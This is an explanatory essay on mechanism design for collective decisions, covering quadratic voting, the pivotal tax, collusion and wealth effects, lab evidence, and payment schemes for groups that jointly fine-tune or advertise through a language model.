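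In 2019 Hansen tried quadratic voting. BloombergQuint's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* reports that the 41 Democrats each had 100 tokens to spend on 107 bills, and that nobody spent them all on one bill. A bill on equal pay for women came first. Hansen thought the vote showed his colleagues' priorities more clearly, and said that members had cast some extra votes for their own bills but had not spent all their tokens on them.

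The ranking was only advisory, and the party's leaders still played a large part in deciding which bills got money. They funded some that had ranked low. Two of the session's most significant bills, including one on legalising sports betting, received relatively few votes. Hansen believed his colleagues had correctly expected these bills to be funded anyway and saved their tokens for others. Strategic voters with a fixed budget should do this, so a low score didn't show that a bill was unimportant to them.

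Colorado's Senate had the same problem in 2019 and asked its Democrats to rank their favourite bills. Rachel Zenzinger, who led its appropriations committee, thought this produced a similar outcome with less trouble. The episode shows that a legislature can run a quadratic vote, but it doesn't establish whether doing so improves decisions, because the two chambers differed in many ways and nobody measured how much the lawmakers would have gained from other choices.

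Lawmakers kept using the system, and later voted through a website run by RadicalxChange, a foundation that promotes quadratic voting. It sent the legislature the totals and destroyed the individual votes. In January 2024, the Denver District Court ruled in its *Order re: Determination of Questions of Law* (2024) that these votes counted as a meeting under the state's open meetings law. The judge called quadratic voting a useful tool and did not object to a version that complied with the law. But he barred lawmakers from using it "without full transparency", Roberts reports in *Lawmakers' use of anonymous 'quadratic voting' system violates Colorado's open meetings law*.

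Hansen had defended the anonymity because it let members vote for what they really wanted without political pressure. Public votes would let voters hold their representatives to account, but they would also let party leaders and allies check whether a member had voted as promised.

### A funding programme that changed its rule

Optimism, a blockchain project, holds rounds of voting to reward work that has already benefited the public. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes how Optimism used quadratic voting in the first round, the mean of the voters' figures in the second, and forms of the median in the third and fourth. The mean lets people report as large a number as the rules allow, so it has the same weakness as a fixed price per vote. The median limits this, because a voter whose figure is already above the median can't raise it by exaggerating,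 but it also ignores how far above the median that figure is.

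## Coalitions, unequal wealth and behaviour in experiments

The pivotal tax charges people for the loss that their report causes the others, so Ben has to pay 100 dollars if he blocks the drain by himself. With Cora's help, he can block it without paying any tax. Suppose they both report −1,000. The total is −1,850, and the neighbours don't build the drain. Without Ben's report the total would still be negative, at −850, so he isn't pivotal and owes no tax. The same is true of Cora. Ben saves 40 dollars, Cora saves 50, and Ada goes without a drain that was worth 150 to her after her share of the cost.

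Neither Ben nor Cora can do better by backing out if the other reports −1,000. But they do have to trust each other. If Ben reports −40 instead, the drain is still blocked, but Cora alone is now pivotal. She pays 110 dollars to avoid a loss of 50, while Ben pays nothing.

Ben can avoid this risk by registering an imaginary lodger who owes no share of the cost, then reporting −1,000 under each name. Neither report is pivotal, because the other would block the drain without it. The tax depends on what would happen if one report were missing, so it works only if each report comes from a different person acting alone.

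If the organisers know who is working together, they can treat the partners as one person. Ben and Cora would then owe 150 dollars for blocking the drain, which is more than the 90 dollars the drain would cost them. To catch false identities, the organisers have to check who is behind each name. Secret agreements between real people are harder to detect.

### What a small coalition can gain

No other choice of payments solves the problem. Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, prove that for any given coalition size, no efficient strategyproof rule can prevent manipulation by coalitions of that size, even if the designer ignores all other sizes. They assume that coalition members act to maximize their total payoff.

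The Groves formula shows why this is so for pairs. If the drain goes ahead, Ben receives the value the others report for it, minus hᵢ. Each dollar Cora adds to her report therefore brings him another dollar. hᵢ could cancel this by rising with her report, but it would then also rise when the drain doesn't go ahead, and the pair would gain in that case if she lowered her report. hᵢ can't rise only when the drain goes ahead, because Ben's own report may decide whether it does, and hᵢ can't depend on his report.

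Colluding is risky for people who don't know what the others will report. In Green and Laffont's example, two people would each gain 1 from a project and a third would lose 3. If the first two both claim a gain of 3, the project goes ahead and nobody pays tax. But if the third person reports a loss of 5, the project still goes ahead and the two colluders each pay 2, twice what the project is worth to them.

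Green and Laffont find that in a large population, a coalition does best if each member reports roughly the whole coalition's gain as their own. Suppose a million people have net values equally likely to be anywhere from −100 to +100 dollars, and ten of them, who would gain 50 dollars each, collude. They do best if each reports 500 dollars. On average, this makes each of them only about 70 cents better off than honesty would, because ten people rarely change the decision.

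Green and Laffont prove that, as the population grows, it becomes very unlikely that any small coalition could gain more than a fixed amount per member. "Small" here means fewer people than the sixth root of the population, which is only ten for a population of a million. If 100 people in the example each claimed 5,000 dollars, they would be practically certain to get the project and would pay no tax. If they had been honest, the project's chance would have been about 53 per cent.

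For larger coalitions, Green and Laffont argue only informally that members would be tempted to let the others take the risk of exaggerating, that the organisers would have to enforce the agreement, and that such gross exaggeration would be easy to spot. These points are reasonable for strangers, but a political party or a trade union already has ways to coordinate its members. Capping reports helps more if the designer knows how large real values can be. With a cap of 100 dollars, the 100 colluders could raise the project's chance only to about 57 per cent.

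### Why collusion leads back to voting

A group might instead give up some efficiency and look for a rule that coalitions can't manipulate. *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms* (Bierbrauer and Hellwig, 2015) shows that the only such rules for a yes-or-no project are voting rules.

In their example, ten people consider a project that costs 4 per person, or 40 in total. It is worth 3 to seven of them and 10 to the other three, or 51 in total, so it should go ahead. Under the pivotal tax, nobody is pivotal, so everyone pays just the 4, and the seven lose 1 each. If those seven all claim to value the project at nothing, the total falls to 30, the project fails, and nobody pays anything.

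People can also collude to avoid tax without changing the decision. Ben and Cora can erase Ada's tax of 90 dollars by overstating their values, as they can when the neighbours report in turn. If Ada gave them 40 dollars each in return, all three would be better off than if they had been honest. People therefore can't be relied on to report honestly under a rule that rewards such collusion.

Bierbrauer and Hellwig's theorem has these main assumptions:

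- The rule treats everyone alike, and its payments always cover the cost of the project. It may collect more than it needs.
- Utility is quasi-linear, and each person knows only their own value for the project.
- Honesty is best for each person whatever they believe about the others, which amounts to strategyproofness.
- Whatever people believe, no coalition can make some of its members better off and none worse off by coordinating their reports. The members can't pay one another, and the theorem counts only coalitions whose members, alone or in smaller groups, have no reason to break the agreement.

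There are also two technical conditions. Nobody is exactly indifferent to the project at the price they would pay, and nobody can use their own values to rule out a possibility they would otherwise have considered.

Under these assumptions, everyone must pay the same amount, and that amount can depend only on whether the project goes ahead. To see why, suppose the project is rejected and we replace one person's value with zero. The project is still rejected, and a strategyproof rule can't change that person's payment. If somebody else's payment changed, the two could gain by colluding when the first person's true value was the one that made the other pay more. So we can replace every value with zero, one at a time, without changing any payment. Everyone then has the same value and must pay the same amount. The same argument works for accepted projects, using the highest possible value in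 place of zero.

Therefore, only the number of supporters can matter. Suppose a project passes in one case and fails in another with the same number of supporters. A third case combines the supporters' values from the passing case with the opponents' values from the failing case. If the rule accepts the project in this third case, the supporters in the failing case can get it accepted by copying the reports of the supporters in the passing case. If the rule rejects it, the opponents in the passing case can block it by copying the reports of the opponents in the failing case. Either way some coalition gains, so the rule must give the same decision in the first two cases.

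In their example, a vote with equal cost shares can't always produce the efficient decision. Suppose that three people value the project at 10 and each of the other seven values it at either 3 or nothing. Building is efficient if at least four of the seven value it at 3, but all seven vote no because each would have to pay 4. The group could charge everyone 1.10 when the project is rejected. People who value it at 3 would then vote for it, because building would cost them only 2.90 more than rejecting it, and requiring seven yes votes would make every decision efficient. But the group would waste 11 each time it rejected a project.

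Drexl and Kleiner also concluded in favour of voting, but for a different reason. They counted the tax as a loss to the group and didn't consider collusion. Bierbrauer and Hellwig's conclusion depends on how much one fears coalitions. Their standard is demanding because it protects against people who know everyone's values. In a companion paper, though, they consider only coalitions that would gain regardless of what their members believed, and they reach the same conclusion for large populations, given a natural condition on how the decision responds to people's values.

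Payments between members wouldn't fix any rule that measures intensity, and they could undermine voting too. Ada could pay Ben 50 dollars to vote for the drain, which would then pass by two votes to one. That is the efficient decision, but she could also buy his vote for an inefficient project that cost Cora a lot of money.

People also gain by working together under quadratic prices. In the earlier example, Ben and Cora bought 2 and 2.5 votes against the drain. If each also counts the other's loss, they buy 4.5 votes each and defeat Ada's 7.5. This costs them about 20 dollars each, whereas collusion under the pivotal tax is free. False identities make votes cheaper, because five votes cost 25 dollars under one name but only 5 dollars under five names. With credits, two people who care about different questions can each split their 25 credits between both, and together cast about 7 votes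 on each question instead of 5.

### When a poor person is outbid

All the rules with payments measure intensity in money, and some people have much more money than others. Suppose a town is deciding whether to remove a bus stop. Ines needs it to get to work, but she has little left after paying her rent and could give up at most 200 dollars to keep it. Jack lives opposite, finds the noise mildly annoying, and would pay 500 dollars to have the stop removed. Under the pivotal tax, the town removes the stop and Jack pays 200 dollars, but Ines gets none of that money.

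If an outcome adds b to a person's welfare and an extra dollar adds λ, they will pay about b/λ dollars for the outcome. Quasi-linear utility sets λ to the same number for everybody. If a dollar matters ten times as much to Ines as to Jack, an offer of 200 dollars from her represents four times as much welfare as an offer of 500 from him. We can't infer this from their offers under any payment rule, because a poor person who cares a lot and a rich person who cares a little may offer the same amount.

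The assumption also hides the difference between what people would pay to keep something and what they would accept to give it up. A homeowner with 10,000 dollars in savings and no way to borrow can offer at most that much to stop the town from demolishing his house, though he might refuse to sell it for 200,000. Under the pivotal tax, his loss counts as 10,000. If he had the right to stay unless somebody bought him out, his loss would count as more than 200,000, which could reverse the efficient decision.

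When there are more than two options, a voter can even gain by misreporting how much he cares. Suppose Tideman and Tullock's voter, who becomes less willing to pay as he gets poorer, reports 50 for A, 22 for B and 0 for C. The others prefer B to A by 30 dollars and would hate C. His report puts A only 28 dollars ahead of B, so B wins. But A is worth 32 dollars more to him than B, so he would have been better off reporting 54 for A and paying the 30-dollar tax.

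Defenders of payments can reply that people who lose on one decision will gain on another. This is plausible among people with similar incomes. But if Ines and Jack are each equally likely to have any strength of feeling between zero and the same maximum, Jack will outbid her in 95 per cent of their disagreements. A regular payment from Jack to Ines could make up for this on average, but it wouldn't match her loss on any particular decision. It wouldn't affect their honesty as long as its size didn't depend on their reports. Somebody would also need the power to collect it, and if it rose with Jack's income, he would have less reason to earn more.

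Equal credits remove the advantage of wealth, but they do not reflect who has more at stake overall, so Ines would have no more influence than someone whose most important issue was the colour of the benches.

The group could also keep payments but give more weight to people with low incomes. If each of Ines's dollars counts as ten, her 200 counts as 2,000 against Jack's 500, and the bus stop stays. She pays a tax of 50 dollars, which is his loss divided by her weight. By Roberts's theorem on weighted rules, this keeps people honest if the weights are fixed in advance. But Ines and Jack would both prefer to remove the stop if he paid her 300 dollars. The weights also have to come from tax records or something similar, because people have a reason to understate their incomes. And Jack could ask a friend with a low income to report a loss of 500 dollars on his behalf, which would count as 5,000.

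Income is also an imperfect guide to how much a dollar matters to someone, since a retired person can have a low income and a large fortune.

### What people report in the laboratory

A strategyproof rule works as intended only if people report honestly. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, tested the pivotal tax and found that people misreported their values much more than expected. According to Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, the participants in that experiment worked in groups of five or ten. The experimenters explained the rule, and each person knew only their own value. Fewer than 10 per cent of the reports were honest, and Attiyeh and colleagues could not explain why.

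Kawagoe and Mori (2001) suspected that people couldn't see why honesty was best. In any given situation, some other report does just as well, so experience doesn't single out the honest one. They gave some participants payoff tables as well as an explanation of the rule. Homma and colleagues report that with the tables, the share of honest reports rose from 16 to 47 per cent. This is strong evidence that confusion was partly to blame, though most reports were still false.

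The penalty for lying is also small. Suppose five people have net values that are equally likely to be anywhere from −100 to +100 dollars, and someone who would gain 50 reports 70. If the others are honest, the lie changes the decision only about 6 per cent of the time and costs the person about 60 cents per round on average. In the other 94 per cent of rounds, they see no sign of a mistake. In a later experiment in Japan, participants reported more honestly when ignoring the tax cost them more, but practising payoff calculations beforehand had almost no effect.

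Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) point to a related weakness. Many strategyproof rules have several equilibria, some with bad outcomes. Ben and Cora's reports of −1,000 are one such equilibrium. They could reach it without any agreement, because once both are exaggerating, neither gains by stopping. Theorists call a strategyproof rule secure if every equilibrium gives the same outcome as honesty. A Groves mechanism can be secure when a group chooses a quantity and each person has a single favourite amount, as in Spiegel's example. Any exaggeration there changes the amount the group buys, so it always leaves the person exaggerating worse off.

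Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2006) compared a secure Groves mechanism with the pivotal tax in *Secure Implementation Experiments*. Participants, who worked in pairs, chose honest or equally safe reports significantly more often under the secure mechanism. Confusion about the rules can't easily explain the difference, because both groups saw only payoff tables and didn't have to understand either rule. The result fits the idea that people learn to be honest when lying visibly lowers their earnings, although the two mechanisms also offered different choices and payoffs.

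Homma and colleagues compared the pivotal tax with voluntary contributions. Pairs of participants considered a project that cost 20 and was worth 9 to one person and 13 to the other, and both knew these values. Under voluntary contributions, each person offered an amount, and the project went ahead if the offers covered the cost. Otherwise they got their money back. Voluntary contributions did better than the pivotal tax at preserving the total gain and at leaving nobody worse off.

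The pivotal tax would have done badly on both measures even if everyone had been honest. With equal shares of 10, the first person loses 1 and the second gains 3 but pays a tax of 1. The tax uses up half of their combined gain of 2. The 2018 draft found that the pivotal tax led to the right decision more often, but the published version, *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*, found no significant difference. The comparison also favours voluntary contributions because each person knew the other's value, whereas the pivotal tax is meant for groups whose members don't know each other's values.

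Results are better when groups choose a quantity and people know only their own preferences. Homma and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which Paul Healy compared five ways for groups of five to fund a public good. A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism was the most efficient.

### Making honesty obvious

In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, obvious strategyproofness, for people who find it hard to reason case by case about what others might do. A rule meets this standard if, at every point where a person could first depart from honesty, the worst result they could get by staying honest is at least as good as the best they could get by departing.

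An auction in which the price rises until only one bidder remains has this property. Suppose an item is worth 50 dollars to a bidder and the price has reached 30. If she drops out, she gets nothing, and if she stays in and plans to leave at 50, at worst she also gets nothing. A sealed auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid doesn't have the property, because an honest bid of 50 might win her nothing, while a bid of 60 might win the item for a dollar. People bid honestly more often in the rising auction, although the two auctions should lead to the same result.

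The pivotal tax isn't obviously strategyproof. If Ben honestly reports −40, the drain could go ahead and leave him 40 dollars worse off. If he reports −1,000, the best result is that the drain is blocked and he pays nothing. To see that honesty is still best, he has to notice that whenever the lie would change the decision, he would pay more in tax than the 40 dollars he saved.

Asking the neighbours one at a time makes the choice obvious only for the last one. If Ben and Cora have already reported, Ada can be told that the drain will cost her a tax of 90, and she can accept or refuse. Whoever goes first still doesn't know what the others will say, so for them the worst result of honesty is worse than the best result of a lie.

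Li's standard may be too strict for collective decisions. Even a majority vote among three people fails it, because a supporter could vote yes and lose, or vote no and still win if the other two vote yes. Yet few people would find it hard to see which way to vote. Meeting the standard doesn't guarantee better results either. Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024) tested a strategyproof rule for rationing a limited supply and found that an obviously strategyproof version did not improve performance.

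## Charging groups that share one language model

Several hospitals in one city might share a language model, a program that writes text by giving each possible response a probability and drawing one at random. The hospitals want slightly different answers, but training a separate model for each would cost too much. They face the same problem as the neighbours with the drain, except that they are choosing a probability for every response instead of a yes or no.

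Providers commonly fit language models to people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's responses, and the provider uses these comparisons to build a reward model, a function that scores responses by how much a person or group likes them. The provider then trains the language model to give responses with higher scores. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) study what happens when groups supply the reward models and may supply false ones.

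### The training rule and the bill

Each group reports its reward model and its number of members. Sun and colleagues assume that everyone in a group has the same preferences, so they leave aside how the members agree on a report. If group i has sᵢ members, and vᵢ is the average score that its reward model gives to the trained model's responses, the provider trains the model that maximises

Σᵢ sᵢvᵢ − λD.

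D measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model, and λ is the weight of this penalty. The penalty keeps the model from losing its existing abilities as training raises its scores. A common choice for D is the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(p/p₀) over the trained model's responses, where p is a response's new probability and p₀ its old one. With this choice, the best model gives each response a probability proportional to p₀e^(R/λ), where R is the total reward all members report for that response.

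Each group pays the amount by which its report reduces the rest of the objective, which is the other groups' values minus the penalty. This is the pivotal tax for an affine maximiser, with the penalty as a fixed amount subtracted from the score of each possible model.

Suppose groups A and B have one member each, the model can give only two responses, the starting model gives them equally often, and λ is 1. A's true rewards are 1 for the first response and 0.5 for the second, and B's are 0 and 1. If both groups report their rewards honestly, the totals are 1 and 1.5, and the trained model gives the first response 37.8 per cent of the time. A's expected reward is then 0.378 × 1 + 0.622 × 0.5 = 0.689.

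To find A's bill, the provider works out which model it would have trained for B alone. That model gives the second response 73.1 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.731 to B. Subtracting a penalty of 0.111 leaves 0.620. The shared model is worth 0.622 to B, and subtracting its penalty of 0.030 leaves 0.592. A pays the difference of 0.028 and keeps 0.661.

A could have made other reports:

| A's report | Chance of first response | A's true value | Payment | A keeps |
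|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: (1, 0.5) | 37.8% | 0.689 | 0.028 | 0.661 |
| Second response worthless: (1, 0) | 50.0% | 0.750 | 0.120 | 0.630 |
| Indifferent: (1, 1) | 26.9% | 0.634 | 0 | 0.634 |
| Honest rewards, but three members | 62.2% | 0.811 | 0.273 | 0.538 |

If the provider charged nothing, A would gain 0.061 by claiming that the second response was worthless to it. With the charge, that lie adds 0.092 to A's bill, which is more than the gain, so A does better by reporting truthfully.

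Because of the penalty, even a small lie usually changes the model and leaves the liar worse off. Honesty should therefore be easier to learn here than in the lane example, as it was under Cason and colleagues' secure mechanism. But the losses from lying are small. A loses only 0.027 by claiming to be indifferent.

### When lying pays and what charges can do

Sun and colleagues prove that without charges, a group can usually gain by lying. A group that gives every response a positive reward, and likes some more than others, can always gain by understating its reward for the response it likes least. They prove a similar result for groups whose lowest reward is zero, under a condition they argue is very likely to hold.

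With a KL penalty, a group gains by raising its reported reward for any response it likes better than the trained model's average output, and by lowering its reported reward for any response it likes less. The group therefore does best by reporting either the highest or the lowest allowed reward for every response, as the neighbours did when the rule capped their reports. B can't exaggerate in this way because its true rewards are already 0 and 1, but it could still overstate its size.

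Charging each group for its effect on the others gives it the best outcome when it reports both its rewards and its size honestly, whatever the other groups report. An honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it.

These payments are nearly the only ones that work. Holmström's uniqueness theorem assumes that any preferences can change gradually into any others, but group sizes are whole numbers and can change only in jumps. Sun and colleagues get around this by using the fact that an indifferent group, one that gives every response the same reward, has no effect on the model, whatever its size. One can therefore gradually make a group of three indifferent, replace it with an indifferent group of ten without changing the model, and then gradually adjust the new group's preferences.

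With a KL penalty, or any other penalty under which similar reports lead to similar models, the provider can change a group's bill only by an amount that doesn't depend on that group's report. If the provider also never pays a group and never leaves an honest group with a negative net benefit, that amount can't be negative and must be almost zero in some cases.

The result covers only training rules that add up the groups' values. Some researchers would rather maximise the value of the worst-off group, or the product of all the groups' values. Sun and colleagues' payments don't extend to these rules, because the provider can't separate one group's contribution from the rest.

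A real provider will also measure rewards with some error. Sun and colleagues prove that if the scores it uses differ from the reported ones by at most e, a group can gain at most 2e times its size by misreporting its rewards. With a group of 50 and errors of up to 0.01, the limit is 1, while the group's total value for the model can be as high as 50.

The stakes in a shared model can be smaller than the gain that errors allow. In the example, errors of 0.02 would allow a gain of up to 0.04, which is more than the 0.031 that A loses by calling the second response worthless, so the theorem no longer guarantees that honesty is A's best choice. The theorem also assumes that the provider finds the best possible model for the scores it uses, which real training doesn't achieve exactly.

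### Where intensity enters

Sun and colleagues put every group's rewards on the same scale. No reward can be negative, and either each group's highest reward is 1 or its rewards add up to 1. A group can show that it cares more about one difference between responses than another, or that it hardly minds which response it gets. But it can't report that its favourite response is worth ten times as much to it as another group's favourite is to that group.

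Differences in how strongly groups care count mainly through group size. If A really had three members, the model would give the first response 62 per cent of the time instead of 38. Headcount may be a poor measure of what is at stake for a hospital department if a bad answer could harm its patients.

The payments assume that one unit of reward is worth one unit of money to every member. Suppose group A has one member, but the model is worth three times as much money to that member as the scores suggest. A then has the same incentives as an honest group of three, so it does best to report a size of three. Reported size then measures how much money a group has at stake. If the provider checks the number of members, it prevents such reports but loses the information about stakes, much as equal credits hid that Ada had more at stake than Ben.

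Providing a complete reward model is also a lot of work for a group, which might find it easier to compare pairs of responses. Sun and colleagues leave that extension for later work. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments for people who give preference feedback in a more general resource allocation problem.

### A test with Llama-2

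Sun and colleagues tried the payments on Llama-2 7B, a small language model Meta released in 2023. In one set of tests, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In a second set, on summaries of Reddit posts, one group wanted quality and the other wanted faithfulness to the original. In both sets, the two groups had 3 and 7 members, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

Instead of training a new model for every combination of reports, the researchers trained one model on each reward model and blended the two in different proportions. The provider then chose the best model from this finite set. They tested two simple kinds of lie:

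- A group overstates its size.
- A group exaggerates how much its rewards differ from the other group's, which requires knowing something about the other group's preferences.

Both lies got the group a model it liked better. Once the payments were included, honesty gave the highest result in every case.

The first finding is more informative because it shows that simple lies can change a real model in the liar's favour. The second follows from the Groves proof whenever the provider picks the best option from a fixed list and calculates the payments exactly. No people took part, so the test can't show whether a hospital would understand the payments or respond to them. If a provider trained the blended models on reported rewards, a group could also influence which models were on the list.

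### What it costs to compute the bill

The provider has to know which model it would have trained without each group. With ten groups, this takes ten extra training runs for models that nobody will use. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts.

The first method uses the intermediate versions of the model that a provider normally saves during training. To calculate A's bill, the provider finds the saved version that would have been best for everyone else. This needs no extra training and never produces a negative bill. But A's report influenced all those versions, so A might be able to lower its bill by lying. Sun and colleagues think this would be difficult in practice, but they don't prove it.

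The second shortcut trains a model without A but stops early. A's report doesn't affect this model, so A still does best by reporting honestly, but the provider may have to pay A. In the example, a full training run for B alone reaches 0.620. If the provider stopped at 0.580, A's bill would be 0.580 − 0.592 = −0.012.

Soumalias, Curry and Seuken point out in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) that the usual payments guarantee honesty only if the chosen outcome is exactly the best one according to the reports. If training doesn't produce the best final model, a group might be able to get a model it prefers by misreporting.

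### Selling influence over a reply

Soumalias and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing from a short list. Their mechanism, MOSAIC, is meant for advertisers who want to influence a chatbot's reply to a single question. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes several candidate replies, with short descriptions of the advertisers in its instructions.
2. Each advertiser reports a reward for each candidate.
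3. The platform gives each candidate a probability that rises with its total reward and with how likely the original model would have been to write it.
4. The platform draws one reply and charges the advertisers.

With enough candidates, the probabilities approach those of a model trained on the advertisers' combined rewards. Even with few candidates, they are exactly optimal for that list, so honesty is best on average over the draw. If the candidates are the two responses in the earlier example, MOSAIC leaves A with the same 0.661.

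In tests with two invented advertisers for each question, 20 candidates came close to the ideal result, and Soumalias and colleagues estimate that this takes about as much computation as five ordinary queries. The platform can write the candidates at the same time, so the user need not wait longer. Advertisers can still influence what goes on the list through the descriptions, which Soumalias and colleagues assume are accurate and easy to check.

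*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of auctioning influence over generated text. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the paper's token auction, each advertiser has its own language model and submits a single bid. In one version, the platform draws each token from a blend of the advertisers' models, weighted by their bids. When a fictitious resort and airline bid similar amounts, the resulting advertisement promotes flying to Hawaii with the airline and staying at the resort.

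The payments resemble those of a second-price auction. Suppose the resort bids 2, the airline bids 1, and they want different next words. The resort's word then has a two-thirds chance of being chosen. The platform could draw a number between 0 and 1 in advance, say 0.4, and use the resort's word if the resort's share of the bids exceeds it. Any bid above 0.67 would have been enough, so the resort pays 0.67.

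Dütting and colleagues assume that advertisers reveal their language models truthfully, because they think it implausible that anyone could usefully manipulate the probabilities of single tokens. Their auction therefore deals only with honesty about bids, not about the preferences behind them. Soumalias and colleagues object that the auction is easy to manipulate once advertisers can misreport their models. They also point out that an airline could pay for every word of "For the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via" and then lose the auction for the next word, which would have been its name.

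### Later designs

Researchers have since proposed many other auctions for generated content, most of them for advertising. They differ mainly in what advertisers bid on and how closely the payments follow the theory:

- *LLM-Auction* (2025) trains the model in advance to respond to bids, and meets the usual conditions on incentives only approximately.
- *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the usual payments from an outcome that may fall short of the best by some amount ε. An honest advertiser can then expect to lose up to ε, and with n advertisers the platform may have to add up to nε.
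- *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) holds a separate auction for each segment of the reply and includes a source with no advertising, so the model doesn't have to mention anyone.
- *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) sells influence over the model's internal representations instead of its words.
- *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) moves from text to generated images.

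*Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns to bidding on every token, but the reply promotes a single winner. At each step, advertisers report how much they could expect to gain after each possible next token. The platform keeps a running probability that each advertiser will win. It picks one advertiser using those probabilities, draws the next token from the distribution that this advertiser would prefer, and then updates the probabilities.

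Each of an advertiser's reports must be consistent with its earlier ones, even if the text has since become more favourable to it. An advertiser's bill rises when a token improves its prospects and falls when a token worsens them, which addresses the airline's problem. Liu and colleagues prove that an advertiser who has been honest so far does best by staying honest, whatever the others do.

In practice, advertisers couldn't calculate these reports, so the platform estimates the values for them. The proof then matters less than whether the platform's estimates are accurate and made in good faith.

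In Liu and colleagues' own simulation, their auction, in which advertisers bid on every token, scored 0.52 on a measure of advertisers' value minus the penalty for changing the reply. MOSAIC scored 0.44. A much simpler method, which writes each advertiser's preferred reply and then holds a second-price auction among them, scored 0.51. The token auction had a clearer advantage over the simpler method in revenue, at 0.83 compared with 0.75.

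### When the provider keeps the revenue

The neighbours on the lane lost the 90 dollars that Ada paid in tax, but a provider that charges for training can keep the money, like the seller in an auction. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that payments are wasted only if nobody can receive them. The groups' payments therefore don't have to sum to zero, so the conflict between efficiency, honesty and budget balance no longer arises in the same form.

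The groups can still end up worse off than before training. In the example, the starting model is worth 0.75 to A and 0.5 to B. After training and payment, A is left with 0.661, so it would have preferred no training. B gets a model worth 0.622 but pays 0.122, which leaves it with the same 0.5 it started with. Training raises the groups' combined value by 0.061, but the provider collects 0.150 from them.

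Sun and colleagues count participation as voluntary if an honest group ends up with at least zero. Zero is the right comparison if a group that refuses to pay gets no model, which a provider can usually arrange, just as a park can have a gate. But if the groups already have the starting model, zero is the wrong comparison, and A's participation isn't voluntary by the standard used for the drain.

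Refunds don't solve this. A's refund can depend only on B's report, so it has to be the same whatever A's true rewards are. If those rewards had been 1 and 0, the two groups' preferences would have cancelled out, and A would have paid 0.120 for an unchanged model. To be sure that A never loses, the provider has to refund it at least 0.120. By the same reasoning, it has to refund B at least 0.031. The refunds total slightly more than the 0.150 the provider collected, and it still has to pay for training.

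MOSAIC has a similar limit. An advertiser's rewards can be negative, and an unfavourable reply can hurt an advertiser even if it stays out. Soumalias and colleagues explain that no mechanism in their setting can at once approach the best outcome, get everyone to report truthfully and guarantee that nobody loses by taking part. MOSAIC guarantees only that an advertiser with no negative reward for any candidate won't lose on average. In their tests, advertisers gained on average.

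The bills don't depend on the cost of training, so they may not cover it. An indifferent group pays nothing. The provider could add a fixed fee, but in some cases even a small one would leave an honest group with a net loss. A provider that wants profit might also prefer a less efficient rule that brings in more money.

Because of the penalty, A would still pay 0.030 for moving the model away from its starting point even if it were the only group. In advertising, the penalty stands for the loss to the person reading the reply. Advertisers pay for that loss, but the platform keeps the money. The platform also decides how much weight the reader's interests get, without asking the reader how much an advertisement in the answer bothers them.

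Groups can also still profit by working together. If A had two members with the same preferences as before, it would pay 0.120 as one group but only 0.062 in total if it registered as two groups, so the provider has to check identities.

Most of these results concern one round of training or a single reply. Hao and Duan (2026) point out in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* that people who give feedback repeatedly have more opportunity to misreport, because they can also try to gain influence over later rounds.

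## Learning from human feedback without payments

Charging a group for its effect on a shared model works only if the group can supply a complete reward model and is willing to pay. In ordinary RLHF, labellers compare responses and pay nothing for their influence on the model. If they care how it behaves, they have the same reason to exaggerate as Ben had when the neighbours fixed everyone's bill in advance.

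### How comparisons become rewards

Providers commonly assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. If responses A and B are worth r_A and r_B to a labeller, the probability that she chooses A is

e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

The probability that a labeller chooses A depends only on the difference between the two rewards. She chooses A half the time if the rewards are equal, 73 per cent of the time if A's reward is 1 higher, and 95 per cent of the time if it is 3 higher. The provider estimates the rewards by finding the values that make the labellers' actual answers most likely. If Nora chooses A in 73 per cent of comparisons like this one, the estimated difference is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

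One answer shows which response a person prefers but not how strongly. The provider infers strength from how consistently she makes the same choice. Because responses share features such as length, it can check whether she keeps choosing the longer one across different questions, without repeating any.

Consistency is a poor measure of how much someone cares. Suppose Nora always picks the response with British spelling, though she would hardly mind American spelling. Omar has a rare illness, and bad advice about his medication could harm him. But he finds medical answers hard to judge, so he picks the better one only 73 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the spelling would count as more important to Nora than the medical advice is to Omar. Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse a set of choices about kidney allocation in which people changed their answer 6.9 per cent of the time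 when they saw the same question again. Indifference, difficulty or boredom could each explain these changes, and the comparisons alone can't distinguish between them.

Providers often pool everyone's answers and fit a single reward model. This model can give the worse response a higher reward even if everybody is honest. Suppose a tenth of labellers would gain 10 from A instead of B, and the rest would lose 0.5. On average, A is better by 0.55. The tenth choose A almost every time and the others choose it 38 per cent of the time, so A wins only 44 per cent of the comparisons and B gets the higher reward. If the tenth gained 1,000 each instead, A would still win 44 per cent, because they could hardly choose it more often.

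Wojtowicz and colleagues report that Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang studied the distortion of alignment methods in 2025. In the example, the provider could avoid the loss by estimating each labeller's rewards separately and adding them up, but then every labeller would have a reason to exaggerate.

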